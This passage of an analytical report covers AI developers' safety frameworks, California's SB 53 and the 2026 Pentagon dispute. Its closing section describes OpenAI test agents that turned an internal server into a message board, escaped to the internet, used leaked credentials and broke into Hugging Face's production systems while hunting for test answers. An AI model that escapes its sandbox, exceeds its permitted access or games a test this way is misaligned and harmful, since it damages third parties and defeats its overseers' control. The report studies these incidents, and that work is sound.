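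The act, as quoted in xAI (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

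California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 without owning shares, which makes the law a more practical tool than the balancing duty. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for these companies, but a public finding that one of them had broken its own safety rules would do more damage than the fine.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety. Each company writes its own promises and violates the law if it fails to keep them, which gives its lawyers a reason to promise less. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping two frameworks. Anthropic (2026) describes its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 as the document for SB 53 and other regulation, and its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.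 According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current law. xAI uses one framework for both legal compliance and voluntary commitments.

The legal documents of all three companies cover the same four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. xAI is an ordinary company and the other two are public benefit corporations, but the documents cover the same dangers because all three companies were writing for the same regulators. The companies differ more in what they have promised beyond that.

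| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | xAI: Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | The four dangers in the European code |
| Thresholds | Four, mostly in words, with a numerical test for automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for each danger | No figures |
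| What must happen | Keep up or strengthen safeguards and publish an analysis of the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Proceed only if xAI finds the risk acceptable |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and sometimes the board and the trust | Company leaders, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | No named person or body |

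### Anthropic's promise to stop

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this a public commitment. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

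Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must delay until it matches their safety measures. In a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which seems the most likely situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

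The case for the change is that a company might not have kept the old promise anyway. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Karnofsky (2026), who helped to develop these policies in 2023, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one original goal was to create "forcing functions", so that a company that had said it couldn't safely train a model without certain protections would have to hurry to build them. A promise with exceptions for competition puts less pressure on the engineers, since missing the deadline no longer stops the training.

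Anthropic's legal form did not prevent the change. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before amending the policy but does not need its approval, and in February 2026 the trust had not yet gained its majority of directors. A public benefit corporation's board could defend either version of the policy as a reasonable balance of profit and purpose.

The threshold for automated research matters a great deal because the duties to delay depend on it. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI is probably responsible for doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. This gives a ninefold gain, and doubling the pace means making two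 years' gains in one:

$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

Developers would therefore need an 81-fold gain in a year, rather than an 18-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic argues that the trend would then probably continue without accelerating, but this choice means that a company could hand much of its research to AI without triggering the strictest rules.

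Anthropic has tightened other parts of the policy. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report. If they justify going ahead largely because Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the board and the trust must also approve it. The trustees could therefore hold up the decision, which they cannot do in most company business. But the board could remove this power after consulting them, because it comes from the policy. Since April 2026 the trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

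Smaller revisions have both weakened and strengthened Anthropic's commitments. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its third level of security must protect against, eight days before it first applied that level to a model. In July 2026 it stopped guaranteeing an unredacted Risk Report to every employee with regular clearance and instead promised one to at least 200 people. But it also promised to disclose each redaction in the public version.

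Anthropic put the new policy to use twice in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its shares began trading. It is unclear which part, though critics quoted alongside the news objected to a race toward AI that can build itself. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei announced, eleven days after the listing, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

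Holding back products is a real sacrifice for a company with new public stockholders and large computing bills, so the pause is better evidence of restraint than any wording in the policy. However, it covers only general release, and Anthropic can still build new models and use them internally. The pause also doesn't show that the policy required it, because since April 2026 the policy has explicitly allowed the company to pause whenever it sees fit. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he wrote that safety depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In this case, Anthropic appears to have been willing rather than required.

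### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

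OpenAI last revised this framework in April 2025, six months before it became a public benefit corporation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised a sharper focus on the most serious risks and stronger requirements for reducing them. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers OpenAI tracks and allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic also made its promises depend on competitors' behaviour.

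On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, amid news of the intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI said publicly that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI paused some of its training and testing, then restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and explained that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

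The framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, on the understanding that OpenAI would add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had instead rated Astra Critical without updating the framework, and was improvising protections such as isolated test environments and tighter control of network access. That is a fair criticism of the process. However, OpenAI did rate its own product at the highest level of danger, disclose the rating and slow some of its work, as the framework is meant to make it do. The public can't tell whether the new protections were sufficient, because the framework has no Critical standard to compare them with.

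OpenAI has also changed who applies the framework. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained, according to an updated account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

The Frontier Governance Framework is the document that now exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, and Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older one. The campaign lists four commitments that OpenAI left out:

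- to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level;
- to have third parties test models and safeguards, where the newer text says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input";
- to have the Safety Advisory Group judge thresholds and safeguards;
- to apply the rules to models that OpenAI uses only internally.

The last omission matters most, because the Hugging Face intrusion began with models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI has not given up these practices. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes sandboxes for models under research and close monitoring of models in internal use. The company could also argue that it would write down fewer internal aims if each one became a legal promise. Anthropic divided its documents in the same way five months earlier.

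The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows why the division is useful to a company. OpenAI released the coding model in February 2026, three months before it had a separate legal framework, and treated it as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53 because OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal unaided for a long time. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy and that the company was confident it had complied with the law.

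OpenAI wrote the ambiguous passage, interpreted it after choosing to release the model, and measured the model's autonomy itself. Its reading may still be what its staff originally meant. A regulator would have to prove that the reading was unreasonable, and it is unclear whether California's attorney general has tried. If the same thing happened now, OpenAI could answer that the Preparedness Framework is no longer the document the law enforces.

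### The numbers xAI removed

xAI (2025) promised in its draft of 20 February that an updated policy would follow within three months. xAI (2025) dated the update 20 August, three months late. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". Since xAI's own disclosures date the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024, the draft did not cover the model that the company released in July 2025, between the missed deadline and the update.

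xAI's revision of 30 December 2025 kept two of the numerical limits from the August version. xAI would not release a model that answered 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, or that had a dishonesty rate of 1 in 2 or more on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would therefore have met the MASK limit. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, the danger xAI was using it to address.

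xAI (2026) left both limits out of the version of 30 June. Its staff still compare models with "risk tiers" and thresholds, but the text doesn't state where these lie. xAI's old figures were weak, but an outsider could check a model against them and catch the company breaking its word. The new version allows xAI to go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, and nobody outside can check a judgement without a published standard.

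xAI also cut its description of whom it works with. In December it said that it identified the critical steps toward a weapon with government bodies, private testing firms and academic researchers, and in June it said only that "xAI works to identify" them.

Other parts of the June version are stricter. xAI added manipulation as a danger, made a risk evaluation a condition of every public release, and promised a full assessment at least once a year. It must also consider state-sponsored attackers in its security measures, whereas the December version aimed to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor". In December, xAI could rely on simple refusals to prevent cyberattacks because outside testers had found its models weaker than human professionals. By June, it acknowledged that frontier models could meaningfully help attackers. Most of these additions follow the European code closely, which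 suggests that regulation influenced xAI more than its sense of purpose did.

### Reports on individual models

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required all three companies to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Before then, each company chose when to publish, and all three have been late or missed something.

xAI has the weakest record. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, and published its first model card about six weeks later, alongside the August framework. The Information has also reported that xAI broke its safety policy, apparently over a coding model.

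OpenAI released its Deep Research agent in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing its system card. That April it published no card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. It has since published safety information sooner for its most important models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) came out the same day as GPT-6 Astra, and the company logs changes to the full card (OpenAI 2026). On 22 September, for example, it added results from revised alignment tests.

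Anthropic promises a system card with each new model family. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it also committed to writing a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 late, on 10 February 2026, five days after releasing the model. To its credit, the company has also disclosed lapses from its policy's first year, including a round of tests that it finished three days late and tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It responded to the late tests by doubling the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

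Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is more candid than a typical system card. In it, Anthropic discusses unreleased models and argues that catastrophic harm from an unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The company also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters. It compared the system with outsiders it had paid to do the same work between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, nearly three months early.

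Outside testing is still mostly by invitation. Anthropic has worked with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits it to third-party tests. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, or if the trust asks for one. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the company must let them publish their disagreements.

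### What the indexes measure

Two indexes score AI companies on published evidence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute's staff collect evidence on 35 indicators from company documents, news and a voluntary company survey. Independent experts then give grades, which the institute averages on a four-point scale. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a company one point for each of 100 items it discloses, such as the sources of its training data. Editions of both indexes came out in December 2025.

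| Company | Legal form at the time | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | C+ (2.67) | 46 of 100 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation since October 2025 | C+ (2.31) | 35 |
| Google | Ordinary corporation | C (2.08) | 41 |
| xAI | Ordinary corporation | D (1.17) | 14 |
| IBM | Ordinary corporation | Not graded | 95 |

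Anthropic scored higher than OpenAI and xAI on both safety and transparency, and xAI scored far lower than the other two. Benefit corporation status explains little of this. Google, an ordinary corporation, scored close to OpenAI on safety and higher on transparency, and IBM disclosed about twice as much as Anthropic.

The safety index covers corporate form, but the transparency index has no item for it. In its notes on company structure, the Future of Life Institute describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as having an "uncommon governance structure", and lists Meta and Google DeepMind simply as for-profit companies. Part of the safety grade may therefore reward the form directly, so the grade cannot serve as independent evidence that benefit corporations behave more safely.

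Both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A company that tested carefully but published little would score badly, and a candid one might lose marks for what it disclosed. The grades also go out of date quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compared the frameworks then in force with the European code, whose signatories promise clear and measurable thresholds. Anthropic and xAI have since replaced the versions it assessed, in which Anthropic's policy still had the unconditional promise and xAI's framework still had numbers. The institute also campaigns, and in November 2026 its chair, Max Tegmark, publicly criticised Anthropic, the company with its highest grade.

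## The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on use, 2026

By 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department had announced AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Over the next eight months the department pressed its AI suppliers to accept fewer limits on how the military could use their models. xAI agreed, OpenAI agreed with conditions, and Anthropic refused to give up two limits. The government then declared Anthropic a risk to national security. By then Anthropic and OpenAI were both public benefit corporations, while xAI was an ordinary company that SpaceX had just bought.

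The Pentagon's demand allows the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the three companies' conduct, because no other customer has put such similar demands to all of them. They started from different positions, though. Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so Anthropic was defending terms it already had, while OpenAI and xAI were trying to win new business.

### "All lawful uses"

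American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person in control. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on Anthropic's later lawsuit. The limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

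In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" wording. Mowshowitz called such language highly unusual in *A Tale of Three Contracts*.

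Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued over the Pentagon's demand by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. He objected that today's models are too unpredictable to take people completely out of weapons decisions, and that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. Fortune (2026) quotes him as telling CBS that some mass surveillance of Americans "actually isn't illegal" and "was just never useful before the era of AI". For example, an agency that lawfully bought records of millions of people's movements once lacked the staff to study them all. A model could now do so, and a contract that allowed every lawful use would permit it.

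### The last week of February

xAI agreed first. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, which a defense official confirmed. Officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude and admitted that replacing Claude with it would be a challenge, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen their safeguards on the Pentagon's unclassified systems, Scientific American reported.

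On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security. Lin later pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since a company could hardly be both a threat to the military and essential to it.

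Amodei said publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. CTV News reported that no American company had publicly received this designation before. In the Northern District of California case, Lin traced one of the laws behind the designation to Congress's worry about sabotage of military computer systems. The department's own instructions had associated such sabotage with foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

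Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with Anthropic in a television interview on 27 February and suggested that OpenAI had the same red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are the limits Anthropic was defending. But the contract wording OpenAI published first allows "all lawful purposes" and then sets conditions, most of which depend on existing law and policy.

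| | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI's contract, as amended on 2 March 2026 | xAI's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most earlier restrictions dropped | All lawful purposes | Any purpose the department considers lawful |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No limit reported |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No limit reported |
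| Company's means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, the company's own filters, cloud-only use, cleared staff | None reported |
| Public text | Fragments in court records | Main clauses | None |

The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's red line because it does not forbid a model from directing a weapon when neither the law nor the department's policy requires human control of that weapon. OpenAI responds that its models run only in the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device. Running only in the cloud rules out some weapons, but a model in a data center could still choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere.

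On 2 March, after OpenAI had signed, the company and the department strengthened the surveillance clause by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, even with personal data that the government had bought. The ban covers much of what worried Amodei, but it does not cover unintentional surveillance, and he had warned in his emails that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

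OpenAI says that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so a later change in the law could not loosen the contract's limits. The published clauses specify a dated version only for the directive on autonomous weapons. Elsewhere the wording is "applicable law", which a government lawyer could read as the law at the time of use.

OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It is probably right about technical enforcement. OpenAI runs its own filters, can update them and has cleared engineers on hand, while Anthropic depended on the military to keep its word. But in a memo to staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the government's business, so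 this is not a neutral assessment, but the weapons clause gives it some support.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, had broken the procurement law it cited, and had given the company no chance to respond before acting.

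Lin relied heavily on how the government's case changed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. After the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin took this as evidence that he did not really see the company as a saboteur.

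The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail.

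That fear applies at least as well to OpenAI, which kept the right to run and update filters on a live military system, so the technical danger alone does not easily explain why the department treated the two companies differently. Anthropic's public stand, or its wish for limits that went beyond the law, may have mattered more. The department told the court that Anthropic had also wanted to approve exceptions in real time.

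The two rulings can both stand for now because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

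### Business lost and gained

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company told Lin's court that the full set of bans could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times the contract's maximum value. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers by explaining that the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in direct work for the department.

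Anthropic's competitors gained Pentagon business. Fortune (2026) reported that by September the Pentagon was offering service members special versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. A headline on the news aggregator Feedbagel's page *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems* lists seven companies with classified deals: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Reflection.

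Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google supported it by signing an open letter that accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. Others filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and other investors with social aims also joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

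Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government partly recovered. In April it gave federal agencies access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei held talks at the White House that the company called productive. According to news reports at about the same time, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, were starting to use the model. There has been no public settlement, and Anthropic has not given up either limit. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus lists the Pentagon among the risks to investors. Investors still bought the shares, so they did not treat the dispute as ruinous.

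### Who made the decisions

Amodei conducted Anthropic's negotiations and announced the refusal. Lin's account of the talks names him and Heck but describes no role for the company's directors or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board may well have discussed a decision that put billions of dollars at risk. If it did, it did so before the trust's appointees became a majority in April.

OpenAI's published explanation of the contract covers the technology, the wording and the staff involved, but not its board or the Foundation. In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking whether the Safety and Security Committee had reviewed the contract. The mission-only rule required OpenAI's directors to ignore the revenue if the contract counted as a safety and security issue, but they could consider it if the contract was ordinary business.

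xAI had no trust or nonprofit parent for Elon Musk to consult, and its charter contained no public purpose for him to consider. He accepted the Pentagon's terms but could have refused them just as easily.

### Whether company design explains the difference

In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), law and business scholars Ofer Eldar of Berkeley and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School attribute the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI to the body that sits above each company. They don't attribute it to benefit corporation status, since both companies had it. They argue that Anthropic's trust takes no profits and exists only to govern, so the business has to justify each contract by its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, they argue, now gives away money that the business earns, so OpenAI can defend a military contract as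 income for charity as well as a way to develop AI.

This describes the incentives reasonably well. It also fits Bret Taylor's testimony that the OpenAI nonprofit was a grantmaking organization. But OpenAI defended the contract on other grounds. It said the military needed good tools, OpenAI's safeguards would hold, and the company wanted to calm the conflict between the government and the AI companies.

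The timing also fits the theory poorly. OpenAI accepted its first award from the Pentagon's AI office in June 2025, about four months before the restructuring that supposedly freed it to pursue such work. Anthropic, the company with the mission-centred structure, had by then gone further into classified military work than any competitor. The trust did not control Anthropic's board when the company refused the Pentagon. Eldar and Ørberg observe that investors did not use their failsafe power to change the trust during the dispute, but there is no sign that any of them wanted to.

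The leaders' own convictions are a simpler explanation. Amodei had argued for limits on military and surveillance AI well before the ultimatum, including in a long essay in January 2026, and he held to them when the consequences became severe. But stated convictions are a poor guide to conduct, because Altman professed the same red lines and signed a deal with the Pentagon. The two men differed over how much protection was enough. Altman also had the easier choice, because by the evening of 27 February the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude, which probably improved the terms OpenAI could get.

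Amodei's stand may also have been good business. In ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha*, Alison Taylor of New York University's business school suggested that he sees trustworthiness as Anthropic's main long-term advantage.

One refusal isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Amodei and his co-founders set up the trust themselves, so the structure partly reflects their convictions. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The public purpose in its charter made that position easier to defend against a stockholder who resented the lost revenue. But the charter did not require Anthropic to refuse, and an ordinary company's board could also have turned the contract down.

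### Whether a company should set such limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Michael argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the technology is used, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off a department's money, but neither can remove Amodei. A general who relies on a model during an operation also needs to know that the supplier's opinions won't affect whether it works.

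The objection is strongest against a company that can control its product after selling it. The evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic could not, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. When a company declines to sell something, the government can still buy it elsewhere, as the Pentagon did. But a supplier with no good substitute has real power over its customer, and in February 2026 Anthropic was close to being such a supplier.

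The balancing duty doesn't settle whether a company should accept the Pentagon's terms. The people materially affected by the company's conduct include both Americans the government might watch and soldiers who might die if a model refuses to help them, so a board could weigh their interests conscientiously and still accept.

Amodei has accepted part of the criticism. He told CBS that Anthropic supported 98% to 99% of the military's uses. He said that a private company could not keep deciding on the rest in the long term, and that Congress should write the rules.

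## AI agents that reached outside systems: OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

Between January and July 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents began with actions that nobody at either company had decided to take, whereas the Pentagon had given each company time to decide how to respond to its demand. Both companies were Delaware public benefit corporations throughout.

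The balancing duty clearly covers the interests of those who own hacked systems, but Delaware's benefit corporation law doesn't require a company to warn them. How soon they heard depended on the company's monitoring, its willingness to disclose the hacks and any other laws that applied.

In each case the model was working as an agent, meaning it carried out a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most of the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. Developers run these tests with the usual safeguards switched off to see what the model can do without them, which makes sense only if the model can't reach real systems.

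### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

On 12 May 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it left a note requesting the file on an internal server that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found notes of this kind the next day and started leaving their own, and the server became a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first succeeded in using this server to reach the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.

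A monitoring tool raised an alarm on Saturday 27 June. Responders found that agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym were using the server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' traffic grew so heavy that the server failed. Staff investigated on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported the main one to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

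The decision of 27 June is easier to excuse than the restart. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so an on-call responder could have taken the alarm as a sign that the test was working. By 5 July, however, OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure. It treated the problem as a server fault, fixed it, and two days later restarted the agents that had found it. OpenAI says the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response, but accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner.

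Not For Private Gain concludes that the July hack was foreseeable and avoidable. OpenAI's later investigation supports much of this. It found that in May, the company's agents had already used login credentials that strangers had accidentally left public to get into accounts on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Anyone who read the agents' logs in May would have known what they might do in July. OpenAI has no evidence that the May events led to the July hack, and it is unclear whether anybody at the company knew of them at the time.

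### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that got onto the internet in July were looking for the answers to their test, and they inferred that Hugging Face might have them. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's technical timeline, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into the platform's live systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, after the agents had taken about 17,600 actions in four and a half days.

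Not For Private Gain reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets its users download.

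Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. It told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), when it still did not know whose model was responsible. The commercial models it first tried to use for its investigation refused to analyse the attack, because their safeguards could not distinguish a victim's questions from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme that offers OpenAI's models to trusted defenders.

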